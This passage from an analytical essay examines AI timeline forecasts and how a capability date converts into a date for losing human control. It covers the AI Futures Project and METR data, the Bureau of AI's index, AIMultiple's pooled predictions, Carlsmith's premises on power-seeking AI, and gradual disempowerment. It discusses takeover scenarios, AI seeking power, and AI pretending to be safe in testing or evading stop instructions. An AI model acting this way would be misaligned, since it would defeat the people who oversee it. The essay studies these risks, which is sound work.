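The choice of target horizon is the other weak point, because no measurement can determine how long it should be. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the horizon Kokotajlo requires for an automated coder from three years to one, and his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. METR's measurements supported the shorter doubling time. In the simple formula, starting from a 12-hour horizon, the two changes bring the date forward by about 18 months, and roughly half of that comes from the new target. Kokotajlo's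 own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The switch to uplift in August reduced the problem but did not remove it. A reader of the update asked why a large speed-up would let a company do without its programmers. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people have to do the rest, the work goes twenty times faster, but AI alone cannot finish it. The forecasters assume in their model that AI will eventually learn to do every coding task, including the last 5%. This is reasonable over the long run, but the date they forecast depends on how soon AI learns to do those remaining tasks.

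The forecasters also corrected two errors that had made progress look too fast. Their earlier model let AI systems benefit from a better algorithm immediately, although developers must first train a new system with it. Including training time slows the final stage. They had also assumed that AI wasn't yet speeding up research, and so misread the pace behind recent benchmark results. One of the forecasters explained to a reader that doubts about the model mostly push back the late end of its range, because computation and the number of human researchers grow more slowly in the model's later years. If rapid progress doesn't come early, each further step takes longer.

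### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The forecasters had little direct evidence for the loop at the centre of their model until November 2026, when METR's report on Anthropic supplied some. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They found that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). They were confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason.

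METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which one can reproduce as

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Even the most aggressive August forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that overall progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. The forecasters stress that this is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, presumably because employees still have to wait for experiments to run.

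The evidence is weaker than the reaction to it suggests. METR thought the overall acceleration could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Its researchers saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but they had little confidence in this because they had changed their minds about it several times.

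Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He said the details could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

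Projections also depend heavily on models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that someone looking only at released models could conclude that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend. Staff who used the strongest one said it made them about twelve times as productive, though METR treated that figure as very weak evidence.

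Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the growing speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
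| Davidson's simplified model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of the six confirmations depend on recent data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent of one another. The February date comes from the small share of simulations that happened to match METR's result. If the model failed to predict 1.7 because it is flawed, those simulations may be a poor guide to what comes next. When the forecasters kept only simulations that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

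### How the medians moved

According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the timeline of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but faster than the group's medians by the time they published it. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than their model's December 2028, because he added time for possible mistakes in the model.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
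|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | About 2027 when the writing began | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

(Lifland's dates for the automated coder come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).)

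The milestone changes twice, so only some rows are directly comparable. The August dates are for a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build than the automated coder forecast in April, so August dates for an automated coder would have been earlier than the ones shown.

News reports of the December update mostly gave the model's default results, May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?", 2026) presents these dates as the group's new timeline and attributes the delay to physical limits such as power and chip supply. The default settings were Lifland's, but Kokotajlo expected the automated coder more than a year sooner. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead complained of substantial errors in the coverage.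 They later made Kokotajlo's settings the default to reduce confusion.

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### What it would take to reach the 2040s

This method gives earlier dates than the surveys partly because its milestones, unlike the surveys' "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), involve no physical work. Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or a strict law would make the real dates later than forecast even if the model were perfect.

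The method also favours early dates. Because the horizon grows by doubling, a target many times longer than today's horizon is only a few doublings away. The remaining time shortens further as AI speeds up AI research. A forecaster has to change more than one assumption to get a date in the mid-2040s.

A slowdown in the growth of computing after 2030 makes little difference if AI reaches the target before then. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until January 2030, when it reaches about 1,260 hours, and then every two years because spending on computation is growing more slowly. It would pass 2,000 hours in 2031, ten working years in early 2038, and a hundred working years in the second half of 2044. Combining this slowdown with the hundred-year target isn't absurd, since a software company's product can easily contain a hundred years of programmers' work, but it also requires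 that AI do very little to speed up its own development during those fifteen years.

Researchers disagree about that last condition. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path from coding assistants to AI that does research on its own. Predictions diverged after that point, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also work in places where belief in rapid progress is common. The sample is small, and ten of the participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, so it can't show how common either view is.

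Feedback could be weak because chips for experiments are scarce, or because returns diminish as researchers use up the easier improvements. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against both for now, though they cover only one company and little more than a year.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also has a year near the surveys' range in its title. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The forecasters haven't moved their own date to 2040. *AI 2040* calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and says that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. The forecasters do intend to predict what the plan would do if adopted, but they don't expect anyone to adopt it.

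## Indexes and pooled lists that name a date

The Bureau of AI, a website about AI governance, publishes a new date for the end of human control every month. *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) gives December 2031. Hardly anyone else dates this event, although DitchAI, a campaign website, counts down to 9 October 2027, a date it took from a forecast published with *AI 2027*. The Bureau does date the event people are worried about, but it uses a scale built from things that are easy to count, most of which have little to do with control.

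### What goes into the index

The index is a weighted average of five parts, which together contain twelve public measures. The data come from eleven organisations, including GitHub (where programmers store and share code), Epoch AI and the US Census Bureau. For each measure, 0 is its level on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 100 is the point where AI "would effectively be in charge of it".

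| Part | Lead finding for October 2026 | Weight | Score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does on its own | AI agents opened 1.9 million code changes on GitHub | 32% | 65.3 | 20.9 |
| What AI can do | None of 10 newly scored models beat the earlier best | 22% | 51.0 | 11.2 |
| How much people lean on it | One in four US businesses uses AI | 20% | 24.8 | 5.0 |
| What AI broke | Courts have caught made-up material from AI 2,282 times since ChatGPT's launch | 14% | 16.5 | 2.3 |
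| Money and compute | Big technology companies spent $202 billion on buildings and machines in a quarter | 12% | 54.3 | 6.5 |
| Total before regulation | | 100% | | 45.9 |

The last step is a deduction for regulation. A "brakes gauge" stood at 39.2 in October, and the AI rules in force took off 5.4 points, leaving an index of 40.5. The published figures fit a simple formula:

deduction = 0.3 × (brakes gauge ÷ 100) × score before brakes

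If this is the formula, even the strictest rules on the gauge would take off only 30%.

The weights and the 100 points appear to be the Bureau's own choices. Readers must fill in a form to see its reasons for the weights and its account of the method. The Bureau describes its field as "AI Governance & Model Risk Management" and has a section on vendors, so it stands to benefit when people worry about whether AI is under control. That is a reason to want the method made public, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

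### From 40.5 points to December 2031

The date assumes that the index keeps rising as fast as it did over the last twelve months:

years left = (100 − index) ÷ gain over the last twelve months

For October 2026, the calculation is (100 − 40.5) ÷ 11.5, or 5.2 years, which gives December 2031. The Bureau also gives a date of September 2030 if no AI rules were in force. The same calculation reproduces that date using the score before brakes, which rose by 13.8 points over the year to 45.9.

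In October the index rose by 0.8 points, but the date moved a month later. The date depends on the index's gain over the previous twelve months, which fell from 11.9 to 11.5 points because October 2025, when the index rose by 1.2 points, had dropped out of the window.

The deduction for regulation causes another problem. With the brakes gauge at its current level, a score of 100 before brakes would give an index of only 88, and the five parts would have to average about 113 for the index to reach 100. If the Bureau caps its scores at 100, the index can't reach 100 while any AI rules are in force. If it doesn't, the projected score before brakes reaches 100, the point where AI is supposedly in charge, in September 2030, but the deduction delays the index from reaching 100 for another fifteen months. September 2030 isn't a real forecast for a world without rules either, because the score before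 brakes comes from the actual world, which has them.

### The same rule in earlier months

The November issue lists the index for every month since 2022, so readers can work out what date the rule would have given in any of those months.

| Data up to | Index | Gain over twelve months | End of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 4.1 | 4.1 | Spring 2047 |
| February 2024 | 5.3 | 5.1 | Autumn 2042 |
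| March 2024 | 5.2 | 2.3 | About 2065 |
| September 2024 | 8.3 | 4.4 | Mid-2045 |
| January 2025 | 15.0 | 9.9 | Autumn 2033 |
| October 2025 | 29.0 | 20.1 | Spring 2029 |
| October 2026 | 40.5 | 11.5 | December 2031 |

Only the last date comes from the Bureau. The others were recalculated from rounded figures, and the Bureau may have revised the early part of the series.

The first date, 2047, is by coincidence the same year that researchers gave for HLMI in a survey held a month earlier. Four months later, in March 2024, the rule gives 2065, although nothing happened that month to put people more firmly in control. The date became later because the index's 2.7-point jump in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, had left the window. The biggest monthly rise in the series, 3.6 points, came in May 2025, when OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex. That rise moved the projected end of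 human control from mid-2031 to early 2030.

Some of the movement may come from changes to the index itself, because the Bureau adds a measure when its data begin. A new measure with a high score raises the average even if nothing else has changed. The index rose from 11.5 to 15.0 in January 2025, when the Bureau added figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI models. It is unclear how much of that rise was due to the new measure.

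A straight line is also only one way to continue the series. The index gained 20.1 points in the year to October 2025 and 11.5 in the year after that. Three simple assumptions lead to very different outcomes:

| What happens from now on | Index reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| It gains 11.5 points every year | December 2031 |
| It grows by 40% every year, as in the last year | Mid-2029 |
| Each year's gain is 57% of the gain before it | Never (it levels off at about 56) |

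Only the last of these matches both years, and two yearly gains are far too few to establish a pattern. The Bureau states its assumption that the pace of the last twelve months will continue, but its headline gives only the month.

### Where to put 100

The Bureau reports that when it changed its weights by up to 10 points, 80% of the results fell between 37.8 and 43.5. If the yearly gain stayed the same, those values would give dates from autumn 2031 to spring 2032. But changing the weights would also change the yearly gain, so the true effect on the date could be larger.

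The position of the 100 point matters much more. Suppose AI would be in charge only at what the index now calls 200. The same rule then gives 2040. Putting the end at 276 gives 2047, and putting it at 80 gives spring 2030. Someone who wanted the index to agree with any forecast in the surveys could do it by moving this one number. (Moving the zero point of a single measure has no such effect, because it changes the remaining distance and the yearly gain in the same proportion.)

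Nobody has seen a society that AI controls, so the top of this scale can't be set by observation, as 100 degrees on a thermometer can be set by boiling water. Some measures have an imaginable end point, such as every business in the country using AI, but people could still be in control at that point. For capital spending, it is harder to say what amount would correspond to AI being in control.

The underlying numbers mostly measure activity. An AI agent that opens a code change on GitHub is proposing an edit, which the people who run the project can reject. Company executives decided to spend the $202 billion. The court cases are arguably evidence against a loss of control, since in each of the 2,282 somebody checked the AI's work and caught the mistake.

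Two of the index's five parts try to track how much AI does unsupervised and how much people rely on it. That makes sense if people are handing over control gradually, as David Krueger thinks. But people can rely on something without losing control to it, as they do with electricity. An index of control would have to measure other things, such as how often AI systems get around an instruction to stop, or how long a hospital could keep running after switching its AI off.

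### AIMultiple's 8,590 predictions

Another way to produce a summary date is to collect other people's predictions. AIMultiple, an industry research firm, has kept a web page of AGI predictions since 2017 and updates it often. The May 2025 version, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, covers 8,590 predictions and reports that current surveys of AI researchers put AGI around 2040. The total combines 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 Metaculus participants and 12 well-known entrepreneurs and researchers.

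Many of the people counted in the page's large total didn't predict when AGI would arrive. The page lists 550 participants for Müller and Bostrom's poll, which is roughly the number invited, but only 170 replied. It lists all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, of whom 1,714 estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Another listed survey, with 475 respondents, didn't ask for a date. The Metaculus figure adds up the participants on four questions, so anyone who answered all four is counted four times. One of those questions asks participants to predict when top forecasters will expect AGI, rather than when AGI will arrive.

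The entries are also about different events:

| Entry | Event | Year on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 165 experts, 2018 | AI can do 99% of paid tasks at least as well as an average person | 2068 |
| Survey of 296 experts, 2019 | Machines outdo the median worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Metaculus, 172 participants | AI passes a long, adversarial Turing test | 2029 |
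| Metaculus, 1,563 participants | Weakly general AI | 2026 |
| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than the smartest human | 2026 |

Dilmegani calls the singularity another name for AGI, so all of these forecasts can go on one timeline. Kurzweil predicts AGI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, but under this definition the page's list of individual predictions gives him a single date, 2032.

The average date shifts by several years depending on which forecasts are pooled and how they are weighted. The three largest groups in the pool are the 2,778 researchers, whose date is 2047, and the participants in two Metaculus questions about general AI, with 1,563 people at 2026 and 1,474 at 2030. Weighting these dates by the number of people gives an average of 2037, while counting each group once gives 2034. Weighting by people but leaving out the easier Metaculus question, which has the 2026 date, gives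 2041. The choice between these years depends on which definition of AGI one cares about, and an average hides the differences between definitions.

The pool counts old opinions alongside new ones. Its earliest survey was of 21 people at a conference in 2009. Three of the others are successive rounds of the AI Impacts survey, which together supply 3,868 of the names. The latest round alone is a better guide to what AI researchers think now, because adding the earlier rounds pulls the date towards what researchers thought before ChatGPT.

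The page gives 2040 for Patrick Winston, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, though he hardly meant it as a prediction. In 2021 a reader pointed out that Winston had said twenty years only when imagining himself forced to answer "with a knife at my throat". Dilmegani agreed that he should have read the source more carefully and reworded the entry, but left the year at 2040.

### How the pool's date moved

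The May 2025 page gives 2040 as the result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the survey's 50% year was 2047. The 2040 figure may come from one of the survey's two question formats, whose answers it matches. By May 2025, news sites had already repeated the figure. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* changed the mistaken median to AGI "by 2040 at the latest". ZME Science reported that surveys among the 8,590 suggested a 50% chance by 2040.

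Live Science also wrote that an average of the data gave a 50% probability of human-level AI arriving between 2040 and 2061. That differs from the claim on AIMultiple's page, according to which most surveys gave a 50% probability of its arriving by some year in that range. A researcher who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 might give it only a 15% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2061.

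The page's own answer has changed repeatedly:

| Version | Predictions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 1,700 | Before 2060, according to most participants in every survey |
| May 2025 | 8,590 | Around 2040, according to researchers |
| February 2026 | 9,800 | 2040s, according to researchers |
| November 2026 | 10,000 | Late 2020s to early 2030s |

The 2024 answer comes from AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* and the February 2026 answer from Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*. Both are based on surveys. The November 2026 version of *AGI/Singularity* corrects the 2023 result to 2047 and adds the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which has a conditional median of 2050. Both changes should make the answer later, but the answer at the top of the page moved more than a decade earlier. The page now gives 2047 to 2061 as the range in which most surveys reach 50%.

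No calculation on the page produces that answer. For the page's chart, Dilmegani takes a weighted average of the predictions made each year, separately for surveys, individuals and prediction markets, but gives no overall average. The new answer is close to the dates from the markets and from company leaders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said his company would have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Dilmegani notes that entrepreneurs' optimism is to be expected because they benefit from interest in AI.

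## From a capability date to a loss-of-control date

To turn a capability date into a loss-of-control date, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance that people ever lose control of AI once it has the capability, and how long that would take. Surveys give rough values for the chance, but their only substitute for the delay is the time from HLMI to superintelligence.

### The formula

The chance that people have lost control by year *t* is

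P(lost by year *t*) = sum over years *s* of f(*s*) × p × G(*t* − *s*)

- f(*s*) is the probability that the capability arrives in year *s*.
- p is the probability that people ever lose control, if the capability arrives.
- G(*t* − *s*) is the share of those losses that happen within *t* − *s* years of its arrival. It is zero before the capability arrives and eventually climbs to 100%.

Suppose a capability has a 30% chance of arriving in 2040, 40% in 2050 and 20% in 2060, and a 10% chance of never arriving. If it arrives, there is a 50% chance that people eventually lose control. A fifth of those losses come at once, three-fifths within ten years and all of them within twenty. The chance that people have lost control by 2060 is then

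0.3 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.29

By that year, the capability has a 90% chance of existing. The chance of having lost control keeps rising until 2080, when it levels off at 45%. Because that chance never reaches 50%, this forecaster has no median year for losing control, although they do have one for the capability.

### Three cases with a capability median of 2047

The 2023 survey's curve for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Putting different values of p and the delay into the formula gives:

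| | Chance of 20% × p | Chance of 50% × p | Chance of 80% × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, no delay | 2% by 2031 | 5% by 2047 | 8% by 2110 |
| p = 60%, no delay | 12% by 2031 | 30% by 2047 | 48% by 2110 |
| p = 60%, ten-year delay | 12% by 2041 | 30% by 2057 | 48% by 2120 |

If p is 10%, the chance of having lost control by 2047 is 5%, and it never rises above 10%. There is no median loss-of-control year for this or any other p below 50%, because the chance never reaches 50%.

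With p at 60% there is a median, but it comes when the capability curve reaches

50% ÷ 60% = 83%

The survey's curve reaches 83% some time after 2110. So a person can accept 2047 as the median date for HLMI, think that AI will more likely than not escape human control, and still have a median loss-of-control date in the next century. The gap is this large because the curve rises so slowly after 2047. If it reached 83% in 2060, the median loss-of-control date would be 2060. Raising p also narrows the gap. At 90%, the curve has to reach only 56%, which it does in the 2050s.

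Adding a fixed delay of ten years moves every date ten years later without changing the probabilities. Real delays would vary, and nobody has measured one. In *AI 2027*, AGI arrives in 2027 and the takeover comes by 2030. The closest substitute for a published distribution of this delay is Scott Alexander's estimate, on Astral Codex Ten, of how long AI will take to spread through knowledge work, which has a median of ten years. He gives no 75% figure because he expects other changes to have made the idea of "diffusion" obsolete by then. His estimate includes time for regulation and for training AI to do particular jobs, so it could be much longer than the time it takes to lose control, though it could also be shorter.

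### How the "if" gets lost

Now ask the forecaster with p = 10% when people would lose control, supposing that they do. If there is no delay and the capability is certain to arrive eventually, her answer is

P(lost by *t*, given lost at some point) = p × F(*t*) ÷ p = F(*t*)

where F(*t*) is the capability curve. The p cancels, and she says 2047. So does someone who puts p at 1%, and so does someone who puts it at 99%. A conditional median contains no information about how likely the event is, which is the thing most readers want to know.

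"If it happens, then probably around 2047" is a reasonable summary of her view, though "around" is too precise for such a flat curve. Without "if it happens", the summary becomes a prediction that she thinks is very probably false. The articles that printed the survey's 2047 as the year of an AI takeover used an unadjusted capability date rather than a conditional forecast, which is the same as setting p to 100% and the delay to zero.

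A reporter could avoid this by asking the forecaster how likely it is that people will have lost control of AI by 2047. Her answer, 5%, already includes both p and the delay.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he was at Open Philanthropy, is the standard attempt to estimate such a number step by step. It considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. This definition is easier to meet than that of HLMI, because the systems need to outperform people at only some tasks.

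His argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
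| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts the third figure as low as 40% partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous systems before release, unless they successfully pretend to be safe. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. But he also thinks that if people had already let that much damage happen, they would be in serious trouble.

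The first premise corresponds to the capability curve's value at 2070. The probabilities of the other five multiply to about 8%, which combines p with the delay because the catastrophe also has to happen by 2070. For loss of control alone, the relevant figure is the product of the first five probabilities, 5.4%.

Carlsmith uses 2070 as a deadline for his probability estimate, not as a predicted date. He chose the year because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right, and he says that a later deadline would give a higher probability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapts his premises and replaces "by 2070" with "in the not-too-distant future". This loses little because none of the reasons for the premises depends on the year.

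In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. An earlier arrival of AI can't fully explain the increase, because setting the first premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives a product of only 8%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises.

He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

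### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, says that Carlsmith's 5% is much too low and partly blames the method. He argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%, so an argument with *n* steps ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever it is about. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%, and 5% falls between them.

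Each premise's probability is supposed to be conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the probabilities should rise along the chain. If the first few unlikely premises have turned out true, a common cause may well make the rest likely too. Soares thinks people rarely raise the probabilities enough, and he noticed the same mistake in his own estimates, which were 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

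Soares also showed that one can instead multiply the probabilities of the conditions for survival. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the researchers are competent and careful. He made up probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions, which give a 22.5% chance of survival. Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks that asking how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, may lower everyone's estimates of the risk.

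Carlsmith anticipated this problem, and his report includes a version with three premises. It also comes to about 5%, though he admits that this proves little because he was used to thinking in terms of six. In his replies to Soares, he argues that some claims require several things to be true. For example, the chance of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after you've won the lottery, should be tiny, and presenting the claim as a single step hides this. He thinks a person can separately doubt that AI will arrive, that making it safe is hard, and that people will fail. Against the survival argument, he points out that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions.

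I​t is hard to see how the number of steps could explain most of the disagreement, because the two men also differ when they use the same three:

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous ones disempower humanity, and this is a catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
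| Product | 5% | 77% |

If Carlsmith and Soares swapped their figures for when AI arrives, Carlsmith's answer would rise from 5% to 6% and Soares's would fall from 77% to 59%. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what happens after the capability arrives, and surveys, growth curves and computing trends provide no evidence about that.

### When the danger depends on the date

The formula uses the same p for every arrival year, which is convenient but probably wrong. When Carlsmith asked Soares how his numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, Soares said he would give humanity much better odds because researchers would have had longer to prepare. The speed of AI progress also matters because, as Carlsmith points out, people have less time to learn from small failures if AI systems go from somewhat useful to far beyond human ability in a few months.

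To allow for this, a forecaster can use a different p for each arrival year. Suppose that p is 30% if HLMI comes before 2047 and 10% if it comes later, and that any loss of control follows immediately. The overall chance of losing control is 20%, the same as with a constant p of 20%. But three-quarters of that chance now falls before 2047, so the conditional median for loss of control moves from 2047 to about 2038, even though the median for HLMI is still 2047.

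Waiting may not help. If people spend the extra years connecting AI to power grids and armies and make little progress on keeping it under control, advanced AI could be more dangerous if it arrives later.

### Losing control before the capability arrives

Under the formula, humans cannot lose control until the capability exists. This is reasonable if the capability is defined as whatever AI needs to escape control, but not if it is defined as HLMI, because AI could take over before HLMI exists. Even limited systems can be hard to control if they are numerous enough or make important decisions, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026).

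The simplest fix is to use a different curve for f(*s*), such as one for the kind of systems Carlsmith describes. Such a curve would be earlier than the one for HLMI, but forecasters have studied it far less.

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it. In one of his examples, a developer keeps a superhuman system locked up, but nobody knows how to make it safe and competitors will soon release their own. AI might then take years to conquer the world, but the outcome is already settled. In another, narrow AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In a third, AI is good only at persuasion, and it has made politics so tribal that no government can take the risk seriously.

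In the second and third examples, people could still switch the machines off but won't. The point of no return can therefore come before loss of control in the usual sense, where people are unable to switch them off. The point of no return is also harder to recognise. Historians argue for decades about whether a government could still have changed course in a given year, even when they know how things turned out.

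### When no single day will do

Unlike a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control might have no date, even in retrospect. In the scenario described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and institutions that no longer depend on people stop serving them. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

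Suppose we knew that in 2035 people will be able to reverse 90% of the important decisions AI makes, and that this share will fall by two percentage points a year until it reaches 10% in 2075. If losing control means that people can reverse fewer than three-quarters of these decisions, it happens in 2042. With a threshold of half, it happens in 2055, and with a quarter, in 2067. Even with the future known exactly, the choice of definition moves the date by 25 years.

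Nobody knows where a sensible threshold would be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding one among the research priorities set out by Kulveit and colleagues, and warns that people might not notice the decline until they have already given up their authority. Sienicki and Sienicki instead define disempowerment as permanent when there is no realistic way to reverse it. Handing decisions to AI is not enough to meet this definition, because people may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. This is a better definition than a percentage, but applying it in any given year requires a forecast of whether people could recover later.

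Some gradual scenarios do end on a particular day. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models one in which small disruptions weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. A forecaster could use the date of that event as the date of loss of control, but that would put the loss at the end of a process that had been going on for years.

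### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops. Sarma and colleagues compare it to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips improve and became a target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any chip company that improved more slowly than the law predicted expected to fall behind its competitors. A forecast that AGI is close could likewise attract money and researchers, and so bring AGI closer.

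It could also have the opposite effect. Kokotajlo forecasts an early superintelligence, but he is trying to persuade governments to delay it by adopting the plan in *AI 2040*. By the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare, he had changed his estimate of how likely they are to adopt it. He would be delighted if they did, even though his earlier dates would then turn out wrong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that scenarios of gradual disempowerment mostly leave out such reactions. In the two he examines closely, including Kulveit and colleagues', every feedback loop makes things worse, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He compares the real situation to a bank run, in which a false rumour can ruin a sound bank because customers act on it. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI exists, which he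 calls a "social singularity".

He is right that people would probably resist, but they might not succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could give governments so much influence over culture that people would find it harder to organise. Historical examples support both sides. Carlsmith notes that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have expected in 1950. Soares replies that governments failed to ban risky experiments on viruses even after Covid-19, even though only a few academics stood to lose from a ban. The companies that profit from AI are much more powerful than those academics, though a disaster that people could clearly trace to AI might provoke a stronger reaction than a pandemic of disputed origin.

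Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the timeline would change under different policies. Forecasters can estimate p in the same way. Suppose a forecaster thinks p is 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, with an even chance of either. Her overall p is 12.5%. If publishing that figure alarms governments enough to raise the chance of action to 80%, p falls to 8% and her forecast is out of date. If people then keep control of AI, nobody will be able to tell whether the warning prevented a loss of control or there was never much danger.

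## How earlier forecasts have held up

Nobody can yet score a forecast that gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but researchers can check whether older predictions came true, whether forecasters judged nearer milestones well, and whether their dates stayed the same as evidence arrived. These checks can give different results, since a forecaster who answers "2060" every year is consistent but may be wrong.

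### Ninety-five old predictions

Von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population in November 2026 was wrong, since about eight billion people were alive when the date passed. Predictions about AI are harder to settle. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a collection of predictions going back to 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had compiled it from the literature. It contained 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

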